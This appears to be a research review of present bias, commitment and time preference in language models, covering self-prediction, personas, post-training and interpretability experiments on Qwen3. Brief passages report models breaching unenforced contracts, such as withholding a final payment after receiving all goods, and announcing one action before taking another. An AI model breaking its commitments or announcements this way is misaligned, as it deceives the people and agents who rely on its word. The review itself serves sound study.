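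Language models' choices about commitment call for similar caution. An assistant may agree to a commitment because it tends to agree with users, or because its training text recommends commitment to people who struggle with temptation. The layout of the offer also matters. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures how often position decides a model's choice, though it doesn't test commitment, because its "menus" are sets of options that the model chooses from immediately. The researchers showed each menu twice, with the positions swapped. When one option was plainly better, the models always chose it. When the options were closest in value, the models chose the same position both times in 42% of cases. An offer of a restriction with a small drawback and a small benefit is also close to a tie, so position may affect that choice too.

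### Commitments offered to models

Five searches of the preprint server arXiv in late 2026 found no study that offers a language model the chance to give something up to restrict its own later choice in a temptation task. They therefore provide no evidence that models demand or refuse this kind of commitment. The searches covered commitment devices, self-binding, preferences over menus, naive and sophisticated choosers, and savings and deadline contracts, mostly in papers from 2024 onwards. They did not cover the wider web, the news or the medical database PubMed, so a study may exist elsewhere.

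Several studies offer models a different kind of commitment, meant to change what other agents do. In *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 agents played Harvest, a game in which agents collect apples from a shared orchard. Apples grow back faster near other apples, so agents that strip an area leave less for later. Before a round, an agent could propose a contract under which anyone who picked an apple in a sparse area would pay a fine to the other agents. The software collected the fines. With contracts, the total harvest rose by 33% and the apples lasted 18 rounds instead of 13, averaged over only five games per condition.

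Even a perfectly patient agent, with no self-control problem, would sign such a contract. It accepts a limit on its own picking because the others accept the same limit. Putting a single agent in the orchard would separate the wish to restrain others from the wish to restrain oneself. A patient agent has no use for a fine when it is alone, so an agent that still proposed one would be either trying to control itself or confused.

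In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) study a game in which two agents cross a board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each agent starts with chips that the other may need, and often one has to help first and wait for the other to help in return. Wyse and colleagues let the agents negotiate contracts that software then enforces, and found that these can improve the agents' joint results more than ordinary trading does. The contracts solve a problem of trust between two agents, not a conflict between one agent's present and future choices.

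Models often break contracts that nothing enforces. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol play the customer or supplier in an eleven-week catering contract. The other party was a program that kept to the contract as long as the model did. The models broke the contract without provocation in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as customer, which typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the food. A Claude supplier delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then stopped.

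The prompt told the agents to maximise their own gain, so a breach need not be a failure of resolve. A customer profits most by collecting the food and keeping the final payment, and an agent that planned this from the beginning and did it acted consistently. In a preliminary analysis of the agents' written reasoning, Sajja and colleagues classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' as deliberate. When the prompt told agents not to break the contract first, or gave them reasons not to, such as future dealings with the same partner, breach rates fell to between 3% and 13%.

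Public announcements are weaker than contracts. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) examines games in which models announce an action to other players before choosing one. In one game, GPT-5 nano announced that it would catch 1 fish and then caught 5. In 4,724 of 8,815 such cases, the model's reasoning before it acted did not refer to its announcement. The announcements were moves in a game against others, so they don't show what the models had planned, but the results suggest that stating an intention may not bind a model that has a reason to act otherwise.

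*Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise what their deployment doesn't allow them to do. For example, an agent that keeps no memory between sessions can't keep a promise that depends on remembering it. A model that accepts a commitment by replying "I commit to waiting" still has the same choices later, so software has to enforce the restriction.

### Predicting one's own later choice

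A sophisticated chooser wants commitment because she can predict what she will do without it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour, using nine sets of tests on 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately). One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objects. The researchers asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

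| What the model received | Correlation with its behaviour |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own results on other parts of the test | 0.19 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The exact questions, asking about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction of where the behaviour is more or less common, and 0.04 is close to useless. The models did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. A model's behaviour matched other models' predictions about themselves (0.35) better than it matched the model's own predictions. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave and little knowledge of their own tendencies. They found no clear improvement in the largest models.

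Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general had one consistent effect, which was to lower the rates of harmful behaviour they predicted by about 15 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure, but it did. A model that overestimated its patience in the same way would look naive in a commitment experiment, and its predictions would give it no reason to pay for commitment.

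None of the nine tests involved delayed rewards, so the results may not carry over to choices that do. Sophistication also doesn't require special access to oneself. A person who knows that most people spend a windfall, and assumes that she will too, can plan around it as well as someone with deep self-knowledge. A model could likewise plan using its general theory of AI assistants, if that theory was right about how they respond to delayed rewards.

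Experiments that train a habit into a model have more encouraging results. They use fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to make risky choices. When asked how they chose between lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options according to randomly generated weights on the options' attributes. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

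*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) finds that a very small adjustment to a network is enough to enable it to describe its own behavior, but that what the network learns is specific to one domain. A model that can describe its attitude to risk therefore may not be able to describe its patience.

These findings are compatible with the poor self-predictions because the tasks differ. A trained habit such as taking risks can be summed up in a phrase, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates that vary between situations. They also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. This improved the kinds of predictions the models were trained on, but it also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training. The improvement did not generalise widely to other tests.

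Present bias would be the most useful habit to train for studying commitment. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model to take the smaller reward whenever it is immediate but wait for the larger one when both are distant, and another copy to wait in every case. The training examples should contain only choices, with no words such as "impatient" or "tempting" that the model could later repeat. Researchers would then know how each copy tends to choose, and could test whether it describes that tendency, predicts its later choices and would restrict them if given the option.

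### A test with prices in both directions

*Beliefs about Choice Reversals* (Coutts and Toussaert, 2025) describes an experiment on people that could serve as a template. Participants choose which of ten amounts of tedious work they plan to do a week later, and predict what they will choose when the day comes. They also give a probability for each amount. A participant may give her most likely choice only a 40% chance, so choosing something else would not make her naive.

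The participants then edit two menus for the later date. One starts with all ten amounts, and they can remove any of them for £0.01 each. The other starts empty, and they can add one amount for free and more for £0.01 each. A week later they choose from the full menu and from both edited ones. Coutts and Toussaert plan to recruit 1,000 people, 300 of whom will skip the predictions in case making a prediction changes the later choice.

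A version for language models could use the schedule from the end of the previous section, in which an agent can take 100 points at minute 10 or 110 at minute 20. It would have four steps.

1. At minute 0, the experimenter asks the agent which reward it plans to take.
2. The agent gives the probability that it will take the 100 points when they become available. In separate runs, it answers the same question about AI agents in general.
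3. The agent receives one of three offers, at a price that comes off its final score. It can remove the 100 points, remove the 110 points, or, if it starts with only the 110, add the option of taking the 100.
4. At minute 10, in a later turn, the agent chooses from whatever remains.

A sophisticated agent with a beta of 0.8 and a delta of 1 would pay up to 10 points to remove the 100-point option, because it would then get 110 minus the price instead of 100. An agent that pays 30 ends with 80 points, fewer than the 100 it would have had by giving in, so it can't be making this calculation. Removing the 110-point option would help only an agent that planned to take the 100 but expected to hold out for the 110, which economists call future bias. Paying to add the 100-point option would indicate a wish for flexibility. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) recommends a similar comparison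 for people, who should pay for restrictions if they expect to be tempted and for options if they are unsure about the future.

Each offer should come in a fresh run, so the agent can't see how it answered the others. The experimenter should also vary the order of "yes" and "no". If 30% of agents pay to remove the 100 points and 30% pay to remove the 110, the first figure isn't evidence of self-control. As in Toussaert's experiment, the software should leave both rewards available after some purchases, chosen at random, to show what the agent would have done without the restriction.

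Seeing its own stated plan may push an agent to stick to it, so some runs should leave out both the plan and the prediction. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) measures how a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, affects its answer to a related one, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. It finds the effect in open models of many sizes. The experimenter could also delete the agent's earlier answers before minute 10, which is impossible with people.

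An agent that predicts its choice in one word but writes a page of reasoning before it chooses may depart from its prediction only because of the extra reasoning. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) addresses this in ethical dilemmas with a prompt that asks the model to predict what a future version of itself will conclude after reasoning step by step. The same wording would suit a choice between rewards.

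The next table gives the most likely meaning of each pattern.

| Plan | Prediction | Offer accepted | Choice if both rewards remain | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | None | Waits | No sign of present bias |
| Take the 100 | Take the 100 | None | Takes the 100 | Steady impatience |
| Wait | Wait | None | Takes the 100 | Naive present bias, or noise |
| Wait | Take the 100 | Remove the 100 | Takes the 100 | Sophisticated present bias |
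| Wait | Wait | Remove the 100 | Waits | Costly self-control, or repeated advice |
| Any | Any | Remove either reward | Any | Agreement or noise |

The experimenter would need many runs to separate naive present bias from noise. If 20% of agents plan to take the 100 points and 20% take them at minute 10, some agents will have changed their choice, but the group has not become less patient. Present bias predicts that more agents will take the 100 points at minute 10 than planned to at minute 0, and that this gap will disappear if they make their final choice at minute 5, while both rewards are still in the future.

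An agent that pays to remove the 100 points, but still waits when they are available, matches Toussaert's self-control types. It might also be repeating the common advice to keep temptation out of reach. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, the price it will pay should rise with the temptation, so it should pay more to remove 105 points than 60, even if it would resist both. An agent repeating general advice would have no particular reason to pay more to remove the larger reward.

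An agent's refusal to pay for commitment would be more informative than a gym member's, because the agent has little reason to value flexibility. It can't fall ill or have to work late, and the prompt states both rewards exactly. The experimenter could check this by adding a 20% chance that the agent will urgently need points at minute 10. An agent that weighs commitment against flexibility should then become less willing to give up the early reward.

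The experimenter should run the whole test both with and without a persona, such as a person who always spends money as soon as it arrives. If agents pay for the restriction only when they play this character, the model can predict how such a person might plan around a weakness. That would be useful for simulating people, but it would not show that the model has the weakness. If agents also pay without a persona, comparing the copy fine-tuned to be present-biased with the copy fine-tuned to wait can help explain why. Advice in the training text should affect both copies about equally, so if only the present-biased copy pays to remove the 100 points, the demand for commitment follows from how the model itself tends to choose.

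## Changing the persona, the instruction or the language

A model that takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow might be predicting what most people would say, repeating a published result, playing a part or miscalculating the return. Different changes to the prompt should alter the answer in each case, so researchers can test these explanations by varying the persona, instructions, wording and language.

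### The case for homo silicus

Economists often work out what an imaginary person, *homo economicus*, would do given certain preferences, information and a budget. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) proposes using language models in the same way. The researcher describes a person and a situation in a prompt and sees what the model chooses.

They argue that training text teaches a model about people in two ways. Some of the text is social science, which states theories and findings. Other text shows people bargaining, reviewing purchases and explaining their decisions. To predict such text well, a model has to learn regularities in how people choose, perhaps including some that no researcher has described. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, so it can apply those regularities to an assigned role.

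One objection is that text records what people say, which may differ from what they do. Horton and his co-authors reply that in much of it, people reason candidly about decisions or record ones they have made. This reply is less reassuring for self-control, because people probably write more about breaking diets than keeping them.

The three authors declare that they have a financial stake in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the code for their experiments, and that Horton is an economic adviser to Anthropic. They present simulations, like economic theory, as a cheap source of hypotheses that researchers must then test on people, not as a replacement for human data.

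Their evidence comes from five published studies that they ran again with models.

| Task | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm | Rated larger increases as less fair, and objected less when given right-wing views |
| Dividing money with another person | Followed whatever values the prompt assigned, but differed from people when it assigned none |
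| Dividing a budget between car safety and road safety | Favoured whichever division the prompt described as the current one |
| Putting a value on boxes that may contain money | Made human-like errors in weaker models, and in stronger ones told they were bad at maths |
| Hiring a dishwasher with or without a minimum wage | Chose more experienced applicants when there was a minimum wage |

None of these tasks involves waiting. The second is the most informative about personas. The researchers told some agents to care only about their own payoff, others about the total and others about equality. They then looked for the mixture of these types that best matched people's choices in simple games. On more complicated games, the mixture's mean squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without a persona. Even so, the predicted share of people choosing an option was typically off by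 about 31 percentage points.

### Memorised experiments

All five original studies were public, so the models' training data may have included them. Horton and colleagues tested this possibility on the snow-shovel question, which they gave to GPT-4 with six political outlooks and four price increases. They translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten versions with other goods and events, such as a bakery raising the price of bread before a holiday. GPT-4 also wrote ten "adversarial" versions, intended to make the same political outlooks produce different answers.

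Agents with left-wing views still objected more in the new versions, including the adversarial ones. Translation changed the results slightly, making "liberal" agents more tolerant of price increases than "moderate" ones, perhaps because "liberal" has a different political meaning in other languages. Researchers therefore can't assume that a persona will behave the same way when translated.

These tests make it unlikely that GPT-4 was repeating a memorised answer to one question. They don't rule out recall of a well-known generalisation, such as "people on the left dislike steep price increases", because every version asked about a price increase. GPT-4 also wrote the adversarial versions it answered, so they may not include the cases it was most likely to get wrong.

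Horton and his co-authors don't consider it a fault for a model to recall a generalisation. They compare such a model to a student who has learned what an equilibrium is and can find one in an unfamiliar game, rather than one who has memorised a single answer. They also note that models without a persona chose differently from people in the money-division games, even though the models had almost certainly been trained on the original paper.

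The comparison with a student works well for simulating people, but less well for testing whether a model is itself present-biased. A model that has learned that people discount hyperbolically can apply this pattern to any sums, in any setting, when it treats the task as predicting a person's choices. Disguising a famous question can expose a memorised answer, but it can't show whether the model is present-biased or is applying what it has learned about present bias in people.

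### Seven explanations and their predictions

The next table lists the main explanations for a present-biased answer. For each one, it gives a change that should remove the bias if that explanation is correct, and a change that should not.

| Explanation | Should remove the bias | Should leave it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of ordinary people | Describing people known to be patient | New sums and settings |
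| Recital of a known experiment | New sums and settings with the same trade-off | Changing who receives the money |
| Playing an assigned character | Dropping the character | New sums and settings |
| Advice suited to a user | Saying that the user has savings and no debts | Translation |
| Arithmetic | Supplying the correct present values | A persona with no bearing on skill at maths |
| Noise | Averaging many runs, with the options in both orders | Rewording that keeps the choice equally close |
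| A stable preference of the model's own | Making the later reward large enough | Dropping the persona, rewording and translation |

Several explanations can be true at once. A model may be giving advice and also get the arithmetic wrong, or it may play a character by recalling an experiment on people like that character. Researchers also need to separate noise from the tendency to choose options by their position, which made Claude Haiku 4.5 look moderately patient.

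The boxes experiment offers a way to isolate the effect of difficult arithmetic. In the economist Ryan Oprea's original study, some of 100 boxes contained money. In one condition, participants received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the other, called the "mirror", they received the average of all the boxes, so there was no risk. People misjudged what the boxes were worth in much the same way in both conditions, which suggests that errors usually attributed to attitudes to risk may come from the difficulty of the calculation. Critics reply that participants mistook the mirror for a random draw.

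Horton and colleagues found that models' answers in the two conditions also generally moved together. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek mostly gave the correct average, but their errors became large and human-like when they were told they were very bad at maths. A persona can therefore make a model appear to have a preference by changing how well it calculates.

A similar mirror would work for time preference. The experimenter could offer a payment today worth $100 divided by 1.04 sixty times. The correct value is $9.51. A model that takes a shortcut and divides once, by 1 + 0.04 × 60, would answer $29.41. If its answers for different numbers of divisions formed a hyperbola, and matched its answers about money delayed by the same number of months, the hyperbola would reflect its arithmetic and would not be evidence about its patience.

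### Telling a model to be patient

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, measured how far an instruction can move a model's choices. They gave twelve models a list of eight questions, each offering a choice between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the eighth. Each model replied with the number of the first question at which it would wait.

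A model that switches at the second question gives up 19 cents for 20 cents three weeks later, which the researchers record as a discount factor of 19/20, or 0.95. Later switches give lower factors. The researchers told each model to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented", and subtracted its average factor under the second instruction from its average under the first. They call this difference the manipulability of time orientation. It can be at most 0.33, because their scale runs from 0.62 to 0.95.

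Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to the maximum. They were also the only two the researchers list as reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. DeepSeek-chat and Grok-3, from the same two developers, did not come close. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future, but its answers to a single prompt varied so much that this may be noise.

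A high score shows that a model can follow the instruction, which is what playing a character requires, but it reveals little about what the model would choose without the instruction. A low score is harder to interpret. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, which could reflect a stable preference or a habit of replying with a particular number. Starting the list at 25 cents, with the later payment still at 20, would help distinguish these explanations. A model with a preference would switch at a later question, while one with a habit would repeat its number.

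When the researchers tried other roles, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini became more patient as a finance minister and less patient as a person living through a national disaster. Telling the models that they were humans living in Iran, the United States or Europe had no effect on any model. The models therefore seem more likely to be playing characters with a reputation for patience or impatience than imitating particular populations. Goli and Singh's results in 22 languages don't support the idea of imitation either, since the order of the languages changed with the model and the prompt.

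The two reasoning models were patient when told to act as an AI agent. Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that these models have internalised a future orientation of their own. But telling a model to act "completely" as an AI also assigns it a character, and training text is full of patient, calculating machines, so the models may be playing that part. The evidence would be stronger if the models were just as patient when given no role and when told that AI agents are impulsive.

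The list can't detect present bias, because the earlier payment is always a week away. It is also too coarse to measure high patience. A chooser who wants a 5% return for waiting three weeks switches at the second question, and so does one who wants 0.3%. Compounded over a year, these returns are about 133% and 5%. The researchers say they compared the models with a sample of people, but the paper's text doesn't give the sample's size or answers.

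After collecting the answers, they asked some of the models to explain them. DeepSeek identified the task as "a classic experiment", mentioned Laibson's work on hyperbolic discounting and described its answer as a simulation of a likely human response. It said that most people switch between the fourth and seventh questions. This estimate is reasonable because someone with a k of 0.013 a day, the figure for Kirby's human comparison group, would be almost indifferent at the fifth question.

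This is the most direct sign in these studies that a model treats a time-preference question as a request to predict people. It is still weak evidence, because DeepSeek wrote the explanation after the choice and may have invented it. The explanation also wrongly describes the step from 14 to 20 cents as an increase of about 30%, when the increase is 43%.

### Reasoning and conversational models

A study of gambles shows more clearly what training to reason changes. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans choices built from three pairs of gambles that resembled published ones but were not copies. They varied the order of the gambles, whether the prompt described gains or losses, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether it stated the odds or showed a series of past payoffs.

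The models fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like a chooser who always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.14 for people. The human figure is low partly because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend not to follow the average payoff.

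The conversational models weren't very human-like either. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with the human participants, at 0.42. Changing the order of the gambles, or describing losses instead of gains, affected conversational models more than it affected people. So sensitivity to wording doesn't by itself show that a model resembles a person.

Ge and colleagues compared related open models to find the cause. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B grouped with the conversational models, and its mathematical version grouped with the reasoning models. The ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B split the same way. The researchers attribute the difference to training in mathematical reasoning. For Olmo, they found no consistent effect from the later stages of post-training and suspect that the first stage, in which the model learns from example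 answers, is responsible.

Gambles are only an analogy for time preference. A prompt about a gamble contains everything needed to calculate the average payoff, but a prompt about a delayed reward doesn't state the right discount rate. Two reasoning models could therefore discount without error and still make different choices about whether to wait. The analogy predicts that reasoning models will show fewer preference reversals, since a model that applies one compound rate throughout never reverses, but not that they will all be equally patient.

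The two studies also seem to conflict, since reasoning models responded most to the instructions about time and least to the wording of gambles. Both results make sense if training to reason helps a model separate the parts of a prompt that are relevant to the answer, such as an instruction to be present-oriented, from those that aren't, such as the order of the options.

### Before and after post-training

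Comparing a model before and after post-training can show which stage produced a bias. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions. They measured how well each model's probabilities for the available actions predicted what people did.

| Type of decision | Comparisons won by the base model | Comparisons won by the post-trained model |
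|---|---|---|
| Games with many rounds | 213 | 22 |
| One-off games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games with many rounds, the post-trained models predicted people's choices better in the first round. The base models predicted them better from the second round on, when people began to react to earlier rounds. Telling the models to be selfish, emotional or naive did not close the gap. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes a model better at predicting behaviour that people approve of, and worse at predicting behaviour they disapprove of, such as retaliation and bluffing.

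These experiments did not test time preference. One bargaining game made the money shrink each round, but the experimenters imposed that loss. By analogy, a post-trained model might predict well how people answer a single question about money, but predict poorly how their resolve holds up over many turns. The marshmallow benchmark used post-trained models for a multi-turn task of this kind, so its agents may be a poor guide to how people give in to temptation.

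A different experiment suggests that post-training leaves much of a model's pattern of biases intact. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on the example instructions that developers had used to turn it into an assistant and, separately, on the other model's set. They repeated each combination three times because training is partly random. They measured 32 biases, 30 of them from the test by Malberg and colleagues that includes hyperbolic discounting.

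Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared instructions. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how cleanly the models divide into groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instructions 0.028 and at random 0.014. Grouping by base model was clearly better, but the groups were still loose. T5 and OLMo differ in size and design as well as in training text, so the text may not be the whole cause. The result concerns the overall pattern of biases, which could stay the same even if a single bias, such as hyperbolic discounting, changed.

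The finding about mathematical training doesn't contradict this, because Itzhak and his co-authors trained models on general instructions rather than long calculations. Together, the two studies suggest that ordinary post-training adjusts biases a model already has, and that training to reason can largely override them.

Post-training may also change how a model represents variation among people. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures how closely models' repeated answers match proportions stated in the prompt. The error is the share of answers that would have to change for a perfect match. Post-training raised this error by 0.15 for a Llama model, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen, though the base models weren't reliable either.

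A model that imitates people may still answer questions about time more uniformly than they do. Suppose 60% of people would take the $100 today. A model that reproduced their mix of answers would take it in about 60 of 100 replies, but one that always gave the most common human answer would take it in all 100. The 100 reversals out of 100 that Bini and colleagues recorded for Claude 3 Opus could therefore come from imitation, even though no group of people is so uniform.

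### Learned preferences and the model's own

The marshmallow agents almost always waited when the prompt gave neither an age nor an appetite. When a bias appears only with a persona, the easiest explanation is that the model is imitating that persona. The imitation may be inaccurate. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a model given an identity tends to answer more as outsiders describe people with that identity than as those people would answer themselves. The heroin persona in the Kirby questionnaire may therefore have produced an outsider's idea of addiction.

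Dependence on the prompt doesn't show that a model lacks preferences of its own, though, because people's patience also depends on their situation. Mazyaki and colleagues cite a study in which people under time pressure paid more attention to immediate options. Someone who takes the money at once during a disaster still has her own preferences, which respond to her circumstances. Giving a model a persona is more like asking her to answer as a child would, which shows what she believes about children. Experimenters could separate the effects of circumstances and persona by changing a model's circumstances but not its identity, for example by telling an agent that it needs 100 points by minute 12 to finish its task.

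A bias that appears without a persona is not necessarily the model's own either. Without a persona, a post-trained model answers as the assistant its developers designed, which is itself a role. This role is at least consistent in some tasks. In the money-division games that Horton and colleagues ran, each model without a persona made much the same choices every time, although the models differed from one another. Llama 3 70B leaned towards its own payoff, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek leaned towards the larger total payoff.

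Such a default can still be a preference even though it comes from training. People learn patience from parents, schools and stories, and we still consider it theirs. A more useful test than its origin is whether the disposition holds across wordings, languages and forms of answer, and predicts what the model does in tasks it hasn't seen.

Few of the preferences measured in models meet this requirement. Wang and colleagues gave four models games about generosity, cooperation and risk. Offering a list of answers instead of letting the models reply freely changed the results of all four in about half of the games. Assigned personas changed the models' preferences but not how consistently they pursued them, so a persona could make a model less patient without making its choices incoherent.

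A model would pass the same test for present bias only if it reversed its choices without a persona, with unfamiliar amounts of money, in several languages, and whether or not it could write out a calculation.

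## Activations and written reasoning

A model could reverse its choices in every language and wording and still have only one way of valuing rewards. To find out whether two evaluations compete inside it, researchers need a definition of internal conflict that doesn't rely on the model's choices alone. They also need to examine the computation behind those choices, which they can do with an open model by reading and changing its internal state while it answers.

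### Two selves in one chooser

Dual-self models describe a person as a long-run self, who cares about every period, and a short-run self, who cares only about the current one. The long-run self can overrule the short-run self, but doing so lowers current utility. In *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control*, Levine and Fudenberg (2006) propose that such a model explains the apparent time inconsistency that led other economists to the beta-delta model.

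In a simple version, the cost of self-control is 20% of the immediate reward a person turns down. Refusing $100 today costs her $20, so waiting a month for $110 is worth only $90 and she takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by a year, the short-run self gets nothing today either way, so she has no temptation to resist and plans to wait. Levine and Fudenberg show that their basic model is consistent with the axioms behind Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, in which people may pay to remove an option they would resist.

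This version is too sensitive to timing. If she must decide one period before the $100 arrives, the short-run self is indifferent and the temptation disappears, however short the period is. *Timing and Self‐Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) solves this by letting the short-run self look slightly ahead. It also adds a mental resource, so that the cost of self-control depends on how much of the resource the person has recently used. Someone could therefore resist for a while and then give in. Some of the marshmallow agents did this too, but a language model has no such resource to use up.

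By analogy, a language model has an internal conflict about waiting if it meets three conditions:

- It contains two separable evaluations that rank the same options differently.
- Altering either evaluation, while leaving the other alone, can change the choice.
- Bringing the smaller reward closer shifts the balance towards the evaluation that favours it.

Each evaluation has to cover both options. Any program that compares $100 with $110 stores a value for each, but those two values are part of a single evaluation.

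### Why inconsistent choices are not enough

A chooser with one evaluation and no impatience can also reverse her preferences. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, study people who are perfectly patient but can only roughly imagine future rewards. Because a rough forecast deserves less trust, they pull it towards what they would have expected without it. If that starting expectation is zero, and the variance of the forecast error grows in proportion to the delay d, their average estimate of a reward x is

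V = x / (1 + kd)

where k is the variance added per unit of time, divided by the variance of their initial beliefs. This is the hyperbola again, so such a person can plan to wait and then take the smaller payment once it is immediate. She has no wish to commit herself, because she expects to judge the rewards better when they are closer.

A manipulation can shift choices in the expected direction without showing which mechanism it affected. In *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, Fudenberg and Levine cite experiments in which people occupied with another mental task showed less self-control, for example by eating more desserts. A dual-self model explains this as a weakened long-run self, but Gabaix and Laibson also predict that distracted people will discount more, because they forecast less accurately.

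### Where the preference appears

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called activations, and each layer adds something to them. Within a layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a step called the MLP processes each token separately.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied these activations in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. This version of Qwen3-4B answers without a separate stage of written reasoning, which makes it easier to line up two prompts token by token.

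The researchers began with probing. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell short-term answers, such as "firefighting and troubleshooting", from long-term ones, such as "culture-building and capability development". It was right about 80% of the time at layer 0, more than 95% from around layer 17, and 99.2% at layer 26. With randomly shuffled labels, it did no better than chance. But the researchers gave the model one answer at a time, so the probe detects what kind of answer the model is reading and doesn't show which one it would choose.

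Activation patching tests which activations cause a model's choice. The researchers run the model on two prompts that produce different choices, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and measure how much the choice changes. In one pair of prompts, the model could choose $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years. It chose the $20,000 when instructed to pick the option with the greatest benefit within eight months, and the $500,000 without that instruction. Copying the activations at the last token before the choice had little effect at layer 20, but by layer 24 it changed the answer completely.

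Across 71 pairs, the attention step in layer 24 had the largest effect of any component. Replacing its output moved the model about 56% of the way towards the other answer. The next largest effects came from attention in layer 21 and the MLPs in layers 35 and 31. Two methods that use less compute, and estimate each component's influence without replacing it, gave broadly similar results. Together with probing and patching, these results place the preference in layers 17 to 35.

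That range covers more than half of the network, and it isn't specific to preferences about time. Attention in layer 24 also mattered when the model classified goals as short-term or long-term, a task that involved no choice. A probe on a similar range of layers identified the number of errors in a chain of arithmetic with about 95% accuracy.

Most of the patching evidence also concerns deadlines rather than patience. Of the 71 prompt pairs, 57 had a deadline in both prompts and only 10 had none in either. In those 10 pairs, the MLPs had little effect and attention mattered mainly in layers 21 and 22. The late MLPs may therefore help the model process a stated deadline but have little to do with its preference when no deadline is given.

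Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The effect of attention peaked 60% to 70% of the way through the network in all nine. In the smallest models, replacing one attention step could restore about 90% of the difference between two prompts, but in models with 4 billion parameters or more, it restored only 18% to 30%. Larger models seem to spread the computation over more components.

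### From a deadline to a choice

The researchers next examined how the model represents deadlines, using 4,588 investment prompts. Some prompts had no deadline, and the others had deadlines ranging from one second to five centuries away. The researchers reduced the model's activations to the few dimensions in which they varied most and plotted them.

The deadlines were arranged in order, from seconds to centuries, but this order kept reversing while the model read the prompt. It became stable at the turn boundary, a few formatting tokens that end the user's message and open the assistant's reply.

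At the first of these tokens, the activations still reflected the deadline but not the choice, and activations from prompts that would lead to different answers overlapped. Over the next three tokens, the activations separated into two groups, one for each answer. The attention outputs changed shape at the same tokens, mostly in the middle layers, which suggests that attention turns the range of deadlines into a choice between two options.

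These plots show a pattern but are not a statistical test of it. By the end of the turn boundary, the two groups were also separate in the earliest layers, well before the layers that patching identified. The deadline strongly affects what the model chooses, so some of the separation may reflect the deadlines themselves.

### Pushing the model towards patience

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations as it runs. Rios-Sialer and colleagues subtracted the average activations for short-term answers from those for long-term answers. They could add the resulting direction to push the model towards the long term, or subtract it to push the model towards the short term.

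The test used 20 questions about planning, none of which involved a choice between sums of money. The strongest push at layer 22 multiplied the odds of the long-term answer over the short-term one by about 3.4, measured by average probability per token. When the model wrote freely about how to handle a problem at work, a push toward the long term produced advice about resilience and shared vision, while a push toward the short term produced advice about deadlines and immediate steps. Pushing still harder made the text incoherent.

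Probes read the preference best at layer 26, but steering there was much weaker than at layers 19 to 22. One plausible reason is that the model's choice is largely determined by layer 26, so the information is easy to read but has less influence on what follows. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that the representation it reads controls behaviour.

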